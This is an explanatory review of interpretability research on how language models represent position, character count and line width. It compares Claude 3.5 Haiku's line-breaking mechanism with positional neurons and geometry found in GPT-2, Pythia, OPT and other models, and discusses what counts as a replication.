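# Do interpretability findings about positional features replicate across language models?

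## Position, line length and what counts as a replication

Interpretability research tries to work out which quantities a trained neural network's internal activity encodes and how the network uses them. In language models, some of the best-studied quantities concern position, such as how far into a document a word is or how much room is left on a line. Both affect what comes next, and researchers have found neurons and other internal signals that vary with them. The most detailed account of one such mechanism is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width.

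That account describes a single model. It is interesting largely because other models may work the same way, but there is little basis for assuming that they do. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model's mechanisms applies to another. Terminology is also a problem, because "position" can mean several different quantities and "replication" can mean at least two different activities.

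### How position enters a language model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and newlines) and replaces each one with an integer. The language model receives only this list of integers, which doesn't include each token's length in characters or mark a right-hand margin.

The models at issue are all transformers, which turn each integer into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, two kinds of component read the vector and add to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

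An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token up to and including that one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head turns these scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's residual stream.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time, so any count over several tokens has to pass through attention heads. The MLP computes MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where x is the normalized residual-stream vector, the W's and b's are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of W_in defines a neuron, whose activation is a single number.

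Attention by itself is almost unaffected by token order. If the earlier tokens changed places, a head would compute the same scores for them, apart from the effect of the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Designers therefore supply position separately, in two main ways.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses learned absolute position embeddings. Training produces one vector for each of the 1,024 positions in the context, and the model adds that vector to the embedding of the token at that position. The residual stream therefore contains each token's position before the first layer.

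The open-weight model families Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen use rotary encoding instead. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common strategy for the usual forms of attention. Inside each head, rotary encoding splits the query and key vectors into pairs of dimensions and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. It adds nothing to the residual stream. For the token at position i, pair number ℓ rotates by i·θ_ℓ, where θ_ℓ = b^(−2ℓ/d), d is the number of dimensions in the head and b is a fixed base. When the head takes the dot product of a query at position i with a key at position j, the two rotations combine into one of (i − j)·θ_ℓ. The rotation therefore makes the score depend on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the document.

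GPT-2 is therefore given a signal for absolute token position directly, whereas a rotary model such as Pythia has to construct one, for instance from the asymmetry that the causal mask creates. This makes finding a neuron that responds to absolute position somewhat more informative in Pythia than in GPT-2. Both methods of encoding position number tokens rather than characters, and a token may be one character long or a dozen, so all of these models have to compute how full a line is.

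### Four quantities and one example

The archival version of the Haiku study, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), includes two short prompts wrapped to 50 characters. One ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The table gives the four quantities at the word "called". The token position assumes a simple tokenizer that treats each word, number, punctuation mark and newline as one token.

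| Quantity | Meaning | Value at "called" |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | How many tokens into the context the token stands | 28 |
| Character count | Characters since the last newline, including the current token | 42 |
| Line width | The most characters a line of this document may hold | 50 |
| Characters remaining | Line width minus character count | 8 |

The element with atomic number 13 is aluminum. The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the period after it, but only eight remain on the line, so the correct next token is a newline. The companion prompt is identical except that 50 replaces 13. All four quantities keep their values, but the element is now tin, which needs five characters with its space and period, so the correct next token is the word itself. A model that gets both prompts right has to combine the room left on the line with the length of a word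 it has not yet produced.

The line width of 50 is not given in the prompt, so a model can infer it only from the completed lines, each of which gives a range. The first line is 49 characters long, and the next word, "the", would have taken it to 53, so the width must be between 49 and 52. If the width were exactly 52, "aluminum." would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how close Haiku comes to using such bounds optimally.

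Token position and character count are the easiest pair to confuse because both increase with every token within a line, but only the character count resets at each newline. Adding three paragraphs before the aluminum prompt, wrapped to the same width, changes the token position of "called" by hundreds and leaves the other three quantities unchanged. Wrapping the same passage once at 50 characters and once at 90 separates character count from line width. An experiment that makes neither change cannot show which quantity a neuron follows.

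Papers' labels don't reliably show which positional quantity they mean. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which studies the Haiku findings in models with public weights, uses "token position" for the character count, the number of characters since the last newline. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found signals in Gemma 2 2B that track other quantities, namely a token's distance from the start of the context, the paragraph or the sentence. They used distance from the last newline to find the paragraph signals, but those signals did not respond to extra newlines inserted only as formatting, so they probably don't track the character count of a wrapped line.

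### Probes, principal components and feature dictionaries

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear and predicts the quantity y from a residual-stream vector h as ŷ = w·h + b, with w and b chosen to minimize the squared errors. The usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

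A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors when the quantity it predicts has a wide range. Character counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43, so an R² of 0.80 still means a typical error of about 19 characters, and an R² of 0.98 means about 6. Both errors are larger than the two-character difference that decides the outcome in the aluminum example.

A good probe score also doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe finds, which is why T-Tech describes its own probe results as correlational. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a linear probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the quantity along a straight line. For example, a point that climbs a helix moves steadily along the helix's axis, so a linear probe can read its height accurately without detecting the curve.

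Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look for the curve. Researchers wrap a large body of text to known widths and record the residual stream at some layer. They average the vectors for tokens with a character count of 1, then those with a count of 2, and so on up to perhaps 150. PCA then finds the directions along which these 150 averages differ most. If three or six directions account for nearly all the difference, the averages lie in a small subspace, and a plot shows what shape they make there. Averaging removes nearly everything else in the residual stream, such as topic and grammar. A statement that six components hold 95% of the variance therefore describes variance among the averages and doesn't measure how large the counting signal is on any single token.

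Probes and PCA of averages both require the researcher to name the quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Sun and colleagues:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) produces a long list f of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder (the second line) rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original vector x from that list. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ while a penalty or a special activation function keeps f sparse. The list is much longer than the vector. Two of the dictionaries that Sun and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 and 32,768 entries, while the model's residual stream has 2,304 numbers.

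Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a feature, with its own direction in activation space (a column of W_dec) and its own strength on each token (a number in f). A feature's tuning curve plots its average strength against position. Some features peak at a certain character count and weaken on either side, and several with different peaks can together cover a range of counts. Features depend on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model, so two models with identical internals could still yield different dictionaries.

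Two relatives of the SAE appear in the line-breaking literature. A transcoder is a wider, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP layer. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict the layer's output from its input. The cross-layer version also learns to predict the outputs of all later MLPs, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns a single dictionary for several related sets of activations at once. These sets can come from different layers or, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), from successive snapshots of a model in training.

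Ablation means removing a component or subspace, often by setting it to zero, and measuring what the model then does worse. Preferably, the effect is compared with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Of the methods here, only ablation gives direct evidence about whether the model uses what the others find.

### Rerunning a study and testing its claim elsewhere

A rerun of the Haiku study would repeat its measurements on the same weights, which would catch coding errors, unlucky samples and overconfident readings of a plot. Outsiders cannot do this because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can test the study's claims on other models. T-Tech did so with GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did so in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B toward an idealized version of the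 counting curve.

T-Tech calls its work a reproduction, which is fair in ordinary speech, but it tested a different model instead of rerunning the original study on Haiku. A failure on another model counts against universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features and mechanisms. It does not count against the original study's description of Haiku, whereas a failed rerun on Haiku would.

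*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels of universality, and models can match at one level but differ at another. Functional universality means that networks have the same input-output behavior, such as making the same next-token predictions. Algorithmic universality means that they get from input to output by the same steps. The paper's example is whether transformers trained to sort strings always learn the same sorting algorithm. Representational universality means that their activations hold the same information, and the example is whether every network represents absolute position in the context. Implementational universality means that individual neurons or heads in different models have the same specialized role. The paper studies this last level by comparing neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds.

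Applied to line breaking, the levels call for quite different experiments.

| Level | Success in a second model | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Newlines come where the wrapping calls for them, at many widths | Newline predictions take no account of the width of earlier lines |
| Algorithmic | The model adds up token lengths, compares the total with the line width and sets the remainder against the next word | Breaks fall in the right places by another route, such as a comparison of tokens per line |
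| Representational | Activations carry the character count, laid out along a smooth curve in a few dimensions | A probe does no better than a guess from the number of tokens since the last newline |
| Implementational | Particular heads respond as the count nears the width, each at its own distance | The same calculation takes place, but no head or neuron has a clear counterpart |

Success at one level guarantees little at the next. A model could hold an accurate character count and still break lines badly, because it never estimates the line width or because it ranks an ordinary word above the newline. Two models could also break lines equally well by different calculations. But a model that cannot break lines at all seems to have no line-breaking algorithm to compare with Haiku's. Gurnee and colleagues add that all four levels are usually matters of degree, and that a resemblance can range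 from a formal equivalence to a shared general theme.

Trott instead starts by asking what it would mean for two models to have the "same" circuit. Heads can't be matched by their number within a layer, because the numbering is arbitrary. A job done by head 1 of layer 3 in one model may be done by a different head in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms might correspond: what they do, when in training they appear, how deep in the network they sit, which other components they connect with, and whether they occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space.

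Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged consistently across seeds at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens of text. Their depth in the network varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which, as he says, is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do. Still, the result shows that a mechanism can recur on one axis and vary on another, which a report that it simply "replicated" would hide.

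It also matters how different the second model is. Gurnee and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, treat a change of random seed as the smallest change available, so that similarity between seeds gives a rough ceiling for what to expect from larger ones. A change of size comes next, and the Pythia suite exists largely to isolate it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same data in the same order. (The isolation is not perfect, since the learning rate and the proportions of the network also change with size.)

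Training data probably matters a great deal for line breaking. Hard-wrapped lines are common in source code, email archives and court rulings, and a model trained on few such documents would have gained little from learning to count characters. The tokenizer matters because it determines which token lengths the model has to add up. Pythia's tokenizer, for example, was trained on the Pile, the same collection of English text used to train the models. Some tokenizers also merge a newline with neighboring spaces into one token, so T-Tech had to adopt a common rule that treats any token containing a newline as a newline token. The remaining difference, position encoding, is the hardest to study alone because it tends to change together with the others. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in data, tokenizer, position encoding and the arrangement of attention and MLP within a layer. When their positional results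 disagree, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which of these differences is responsible.

A negative result may also mean only that the researchers probed for the wrong quantity. In the Haiku study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without a feature dictionary, by probing and by swapping activations between prompts, and made little progress. They later concluded that they had been training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of current token position and line width. Another team using the same probes on a different model could have reported that it does not represent a count, even if it did.

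## Token-position neurons compared across random seeds and model families

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 medium models trained by a Stanford group. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights. The researchers then repeated the comparison with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m. Some of the neurons that recurred respond to absolute token position.

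### Excess correlation and the rotated baseline

Call the five models a to e. Gurnee and colleagues ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each neuron i in model a and each neuron j in another model, they computed the Pearson correlation of the two activations:

ρ_ij = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v is a neuron's activation on a token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the dataset. A correlation near 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall on the same tokens. Each neuron in model a then gets a single score, its excess correlation:

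ϱ_i = (1/|M|) Σ_{m∈M} ( max_{j∈N(m)} ρ_ij − max_{j∈N_R(m)} ρ̄_ij )

M is the set of the other four models, and N(m) is the set of neurons in model m, so the first maximum is the correlation between neuron i and its best match in that model. N_R(m) is a set of artificial neurons, which the researchers made by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This matrix is approximately a rotation, and it turns each neuron into a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. The second maximum is neuron i's highest correlation with any of these mixtures.

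The subtraction matters because the best of nearly 100,000 candidates can match well by chance. Two models might also contain the same information without any particular neuron representing it, and then a random mixture of neurons would match about as well as a real neuron. Subtracting the baseline leaves the similarity that depends on individual neurons.

In an invented example, a neuron's best matches in models b to e have correlations of 0.82, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.75, which average 0.80. The best mixtures reach 0.22, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.21, which average 0.22, so the excess correlation is 0.58. Another neuron with an average best match of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.45 would score only 0.15, because most of its apparent similarity would remain after the scrambling.

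Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if it scores above 0.5, though they note that no principle dictates this threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons pass, which is 1.27%, although they report 1.23%. The share is 1.26% in Pythia-160m and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one seed usually has one in the others. Among universal neurons, the gap between the best and worst matches across the four models averages 0.105. Matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths.

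The paper suggests that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which would explain GPT-2 small's unusually high share. But Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 small, with less than a third of its share of universal neurons, so size can't be the whole explanation. The paper doesn't resolve the question.

### The position neurons in GPT-2

To find neurons that follow absolute position, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly neurons' activations depend on token position, using a test from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023). The neurons they found have a variety of tuning curves and are mostly in the first three layers. Gurnee and colleagues plot 20 of them from GPT-2 small, besides a few introductory examples, but don't give a total.

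The paper also doesn't report how closely position neurons match between seeds. Since it presents them as universal neurons, each should have an excess correlation above 0.5, but that is a fairly loose threshold. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.6 share only 36% of their variance, so a pair could meet the threshold with visibly different tuning curves. The examples also all come from GPT-2, which receives absolute position directly. The Pythia figure covers universal neurons of every kind, so it doesn't establish that position neurons recur in a model with rotary embeddings.

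Gurnee and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that these neurons exist, since GPT-2 could have learned to encode their contribution directly in its position embeddings.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. They found that 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps (a quarter of the training run), 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. These shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because they scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. The share also depends heavily on the cutoff. At 300,000 steps, it is 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

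More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Persistence exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lowest in layers 2 to 5 (counting from 0). Nandan and colleagues then set universal neurons to zero and measured the increase in the model's loss and the shift in its predicted probabilities. Both were substantial, and zeroing universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Zeroing the non-universal neurons changed little.

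We would be cautious about that last comparison. The paper describes it as an ablation of all the non-universal neurons, which would mean that removing about 95% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons barely affects the model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing one deletes more than removing a typical neuron. Nandan and colleagues don't treat position neurons separately, and they leave the ablation of neuron families to future work. The first layer also contains many neurons that detect particular words, so its large effect can't be attributed to position.

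### Why agreement between seeds is the easiest test

The five GPT-2 models share a tokenizer, a training set, an architecture and a way of encoding position, so a neuron that recurs in all of them might depend on any of these. Although the models have so much in common, only a few percent of their neurons passed, and those neurons have met only the lowest requirement.

The low share of universal neurons may understate how similar the models are in other ways, because the rotated baseline deliberately removes any similarity that isn't tied to single neurons. For example, models trained from different seeds could all represent a quantity along the same curve in a few dimensions, with the curve pointing in a different direction in each model, and the method might find no universal neuron for it.

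In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained four seeds of a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. For each head and each token, they estimated how closely damage to the head's weights is associated with damage to the prediction of that token, then drew a map that places tokens with similar scores close together. One region, which they call the spacing fin, contains spaces and newlines that follow other spaces and newlines, arranged roughly by how many come before. The map looked much the same in all four seeds, even though the heads responsible for tasks such as continuing a repeated phrase differed.

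The spacing fin is somewhat relevant to line breaking because its count restarts after every word, as a character count does after every newline. But it counts tokens rather than characters, and Wang and colleagues don't yet know how the model computes it.

### Position neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues had studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT has learned position embeddings, like GPT-2, and its neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so each neuron is either on or off at any token. The researchers ran 2,048-token passages from Wikipedia, a mathematics dataset and a code dataset, and computed the mutual information between a neuron's state and the token position:

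I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions, f_p is the fraction of passages in which the neuron is on at position p, and f is the average of f_p over all positions. If position makes no difference, every f_p equals f and the sum is zero. A neuron that is always on in the first half of the context and always off in the second scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The cutoff was 0.05, and a neuron that is on 66% of the time in one half and 34% in the other would just pass. Neurons labeled "positional" can therefore range from near-perfect position detectors to neurons with a moderate preference.

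In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the context. Their patterns are nearly identical apart from a shift. Together they cover all positions, and none is redundant. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models had none, and instead used neurons that respond to broader ranges of positions, such as one that never fires beyond a certain position.

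The models encode position in the same way, but their positional neurons still change with size, which is evidence against a simple form of universality. However, each size is a single training run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed. Whether a finding replicates can also depend on how long the model was trained. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model, oscillating neurons were present after 300,000 batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000.

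### The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

GPT-2's position embeddings are learned, so their shape can also be compared between models. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied PCA to GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional position vectors. Three dimensions held about 90% of the variance, and the positions formed a helix in those dimensions. Eight of nine GPT-2 models, including five trained at Stanford, showed a clear helix, but the largest, GPT-2 XL, did not. The Stanford helices were shakier, with more loops and less of their variance in three dimensions.

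The helical pattern is less dependable outside GPT-2. In a helix, the similarity between two position vectors rises and falls periodically with the distance between them. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) tests for this in other models with learned position embeddings. OPT-350M resembled GPT-2, but the smaller and larger OPT models tested did not. Small models from Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, showed periodic similarity, while in the 6.7-billion-parameter version similarity tended simply to decline with distance. Training data also affected the result, as GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles showed only a weak decline over about 450 tokens.

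OPT-350M is unusual in both lines of work. Voita and colleagues found that it differs from the other OPT models in several respects, and noted that it normalizes activations after each attention and MLP block instead of before. GPT-2 normalizes before each block, so this doesn't explain why OPT-350M and GPT-2 have similar embeddings. OPT-125M has the ten neatly spaced neurons but lacks GPT-2's periodic embeddings, which suggests that one kind of positional regularity can occur without the other.

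### Position without position embeddings

A language model can represent position without position embeddings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding. Absolute position could still be estimated surprisingly well from the models' internal activations, and the models' predictions were only slightly worse than those of ordinary models. The result did not extend to masked language models, which see the text on both sides of a missing word. Haviv and colleagues therefore suspected that the models infer position from the causal mask, which hides later tokens. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the first token gets a weight of 1/n at position n, so the weight indicates the position.

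In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita and colleagues trained a version of their 125-million-parameter model without position encoding and found many strongly positional neurons, but no oscillating ones. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes that the positional signal in such models has a different source, the similarity between nearby embeddings.

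Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, compared positional geometry across model families that encode position differently. They averaged the residual stream at each token position over thousands of passages, then subtracted the overall mean. The results formed a smooth, low-dimensional and often spiral curve in all four pretrained families. The table gives their measurements on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, averaged across layers. Relative size compares the positional part with the activations as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1.

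| Model | How it receives position | Estimated dimensions | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors added to tokens | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | Learned vectors added to tokens | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | Penalty on attention to distant tokens | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary encoding | 9.4 | 0.14 |

This is the broadest agreement in the work on token position. The number of dimensions hardly changes across models, but the signal is much weaker in the two that don't add position vectors. A low-dimensional position curve seems to be common across families and to vary in prominence with the architecture.

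### Why token position says little about character count

All of these tests detect activity that depends on token position regardless of the text, but the number of characters since the last line break depends on the text. At token position 300, one document may be three characters into a line and another seventy. A neuron that fires whenever this count is between 40 and 50 would therefore fire about equally often at every token position and score close to zero on the mutual-information test. Song and Zhong's averages would cancel it out in the same way, so neither method could have found a character-counting mechanism, however strong it was.

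Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating neuron activations token by token, but their data leave out newline tokens, where the count resets. None of the neuron families they name concerns line length.

Voita and colleagues mention that Karpathy and colleagues found neurons for line length in recurrent networks in 2015. Those networks processed text one character at a time, so they only had to count steps, whereas a transformer has to add up the lengths of its tokens.

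## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of a line

To study character count directly, Gurnee and colleagues needed text in which they knew the count at every token. They took a collection of varied prose, removed the newlines and inserted new ones so that each line held as many whole words as would fit in k characters. They did this for 28 widths, from k = 15 to k = 150 in steps of 5.

The paper's example is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The first four lines are 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters long. The first line stops at 34 because adding the next word, "fathers", would have made it 42.

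Using 28 widths separates character count from line width, but less well for high counts. An average over tokens with a count of 10 mixes all 28 widths. A count of 148, however, occurs only near the end of a line in text wrapped to 150 characters, so an average over tokens with that count also reflects the wide line and its approaching end.

The researchers also checked that Haiku can do the task by running it on 200 prose sequences wrapped to widths from 20 to 140 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave newlines a high probability in the right places at every width. Even a perfect count would leave some errors, because the model may predict the wrong next word. Gurnee and colleagues add that even tiny models can break lines given enough context. They cite earlier work that clustered the predictions of the smallest Pythia model and found that one of the top 400 clusters was for newlines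 in fixed-width text.

### Ten features along a curve

The researchers began by drawing an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. The graph shows which dictionary features raised or lowered the activity of which others, ending at the predicted token. The features came from a crosscoder with 10 million entries. Two features active at "called" seemed to respond to character counts of 35–55 and 45–65. These ranges are approximate, since the true count there is 42, slightly outside the second range.

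To find more features of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues computed each feature's average activation at each character count. They found ten features in the model's early layers whose averages changed smoothly and by a large amount. Each peaks at a different count, and for most counts, two are active. Their tuning curves widen as the count grows, so the features are less precise toward the end of a long line. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

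The number of features, ten, depends partly on how the researchers chose them. The dictionary also contains features that respond to a range of counts mainly in wide documents, or mainly near the end of a line. But dictionaries of other sizes gave similar tuning curves, so the basic pattern doesn't seem to be specific to one training run.

In the second approach, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages, without using the dictionary. Six components capture 95% of the variance. Plotted in the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. The next three components show a more complicated twist.

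To connect the two descriptions, the researchers rebuilt each residual-stream vector from the ten features alone:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₀d₁₀

Here f_i is the strength of feature i on the token and d_i is its direction in the residual stream. The researchers averaged the rebuilt vectors by character count and plotted them in the same six dimensions. The resulting curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the ten feature directions. Each feature marks a place on the curve, and mixtures of two or three neighboring features represent the points in between.

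On this view, one can estimate the count at a token by projecting the token's vector into the six dimensions and finding the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the projected vector as a measure of the model's confidence in the estimate.

Because the features and the curve agree, researchers can test the finding in another model by looking for the features' tuning curves or, if they have no feature dictionary, for the curve itself. If the Haiku account holds for that model, both searches should succeed.

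### What the probes add

The fourth view of character count comes from 150 logistic probes, one for each count. Each probe has a weight vector p_c, and together they turn a residual-stream vector x into a probability for every possible count:

P(count = c) = exp(p_c·x) / Σ_j exp(p_j·x)

Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't assume that the count increases along a single direction. The probes, trained after layer 1, have a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance among the probes' 150 weight vectors. The probes' responses widen at higher counts, as the features' do. Each response also rises slightly again some distance from its peak, which the paper calls ringing.

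Gurnee and colleagues attribute the error of 5 characters to noise in the representation, which is consistent with how broad the features are. Probes trained after each of the first four layers are more sharply tuned with each layer, so the model's estimate is better in the later layers than in layer 1. The researchers did not study how Haiku allows for the remaining uncertainty.

A linear probe fitted after layer 1 does about as well, with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't prove that Haiku stores the count along a straight line.

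Suppose, for example, that the 150 counts lie at equal intervals around half a circle, so that count c has the angle θ = πc/150 and the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). No part of this arrangement is straight, but cos θ falls steadily from about 1 to −1 as the count rises, so a linear probe can use the first coordinate and ignore the second. The best such probe has an R² of about 96/π⁴, or 0.9855, which is almost exactly Haiku's figure. R² doesn't show that the probe's errors are systematic, with the lowest counts placed about 14 characters too high and the highest about 14 too low.

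If the averages lay on a straight line, one principal component would hold all of their variance, but Haiku's averages need six components to reach 95%. The tuning curves are further evidence that the averages don't lie on a straight line. A crosscoder feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and sets it to zero below a threshold. Along a straight line, that sum could only rise or only fall with the count, so a feature that peaks in the middle of the range and fades on both sides is hard to explain without a curve.

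### Line width, characters remaining and token length

Haiku has separate representations of the other quantities it needs for line breaking. The table shows where Gurnee and colleagues found each one and how many principal components they report for it. The percentages describe different sets of vectors, so they can't be used to rank the representations by strength.

| Quantity | Where it appears | Components and share of variance |
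|---|---|---|
| Token length | Token embeddings | 3 components, 70% |
| Character count | Tokens throughout the line, from the early layers | 6 components, 95% |
| Line width | Newline tokens | No figure given |
| Characters remaining | From about a third of the way through the model | 2 components, 92% |

Haiku's token embeddings carry information about token length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens at each length from 1 to 14 characters. In the first two principal components, the averages form a rough circle, and the third component oscillates. Layer 0 also has overlapping features for short, medium and long words. Some common tokens activate none of these features. The researchers suspect that a feature specific to each such token partly represents its length instead.

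The line-width features activate on newline tokens and respond to the number of characters in the line that just ended, which may be less than the width of the document. In the Gettysburg example, the first newline comes after 34 characters, although the width is 40. Haiku has to combine several such lengths into an estimate of the width, and the paper does not establish how. The model might take the longest line so far or give more weight to recent lines. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, later found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct similarly stores the length of a repeated string on the delimiter that closes it.

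Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character count and line width along related but distinct directions. The probe vector for a count of 80, for example, is more similar to the vector for a width of 80 than to those for other widths. But according to the archival version by Gurnee and colleagues, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors reaches only about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A probe trained on tokens in the middle of lines would therefore probably do badly on newline tokens, even though both involve a number of characters.

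Attention heads compare the character count with the line width to estimate how many characters remain. The researchers trained probes for this quantity on values below 40. This quantity has a much smaller range than the character count, which may be why two dimensions are nearly enough to represent it. The features for characters remaining respond as the end of the line approaches, regardless of the length of the next word.

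The model uses the next word later in the calculation. At about 90% of the model's depth, the researchers averaged activations by the number of characters remaining and, separately, by the length of the next token. The two sets of averages vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If the model adds a vector from each set, a flat boundary can separate the sums for tokens that fit on the line from the sums for those that don't.

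On real data, this boundary predicts newlines with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it ranks a random token that a newline should follow above a random token that a newline should not follow. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's mistakes about the next word. The researchers used the length of the actual next word as their label, so the averages assume that Haiku always predicts that word correctly. They acknowledge that the full calculation must be more complicated, particularly for words with several tokens.

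### Early line breaks and tables

Another group of features represents how much room was left when a line ended, which helps the model predict the word after the newline. The first line of the Gettysburg example ends 6 characters short of the width, so the next word must have at least 6 characters, or it would have fit. The next word is "fathers", which has 7. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a researcher who only looked at examples where these features are active might dismiss them as generic newline features.

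Haiku also represents position in Markdown tables, a plain-text format that separates columns with vertical bars. Using 20 synthetic tables, the researchers found features that respond to the bars in a particular row and others that respond to the bars in a particular column. They then trained probes for row and column numbers on larger tables. The probe vectors form curves like the seam of a baseball, and the pattern of similarities between them resembles the one for character count.

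A row number is unrelated to the number of characters in a line, so this kind of geometry isn't specific to line breaking. That makes it somewhat more likely that other models use it too. But both results come from the same trained model, and the evidence on tables comes only from features and probes. The paper reports no experiment that changes the table representations to see whether Haiku's predictions change.

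### Why the first attempt failed

When Gurnee and colleagues tried to find the mechanism by probing and swapping activations, they had not yet distinguished character count from line width, and they did not expect the width to appear only on newline tokens. They began with one-dimensional linear regression, which can find a direction that follows the count but cannot reveal the curve.

The feature dictionary turned up dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, but the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish them by reading the passages in which they were active. They understood the features only after testing them on synthetic text with known counts and widths. The researchers think they probably would not have reached a clear account without the dictionary, but the rewrapped prose seems to have been just as important.

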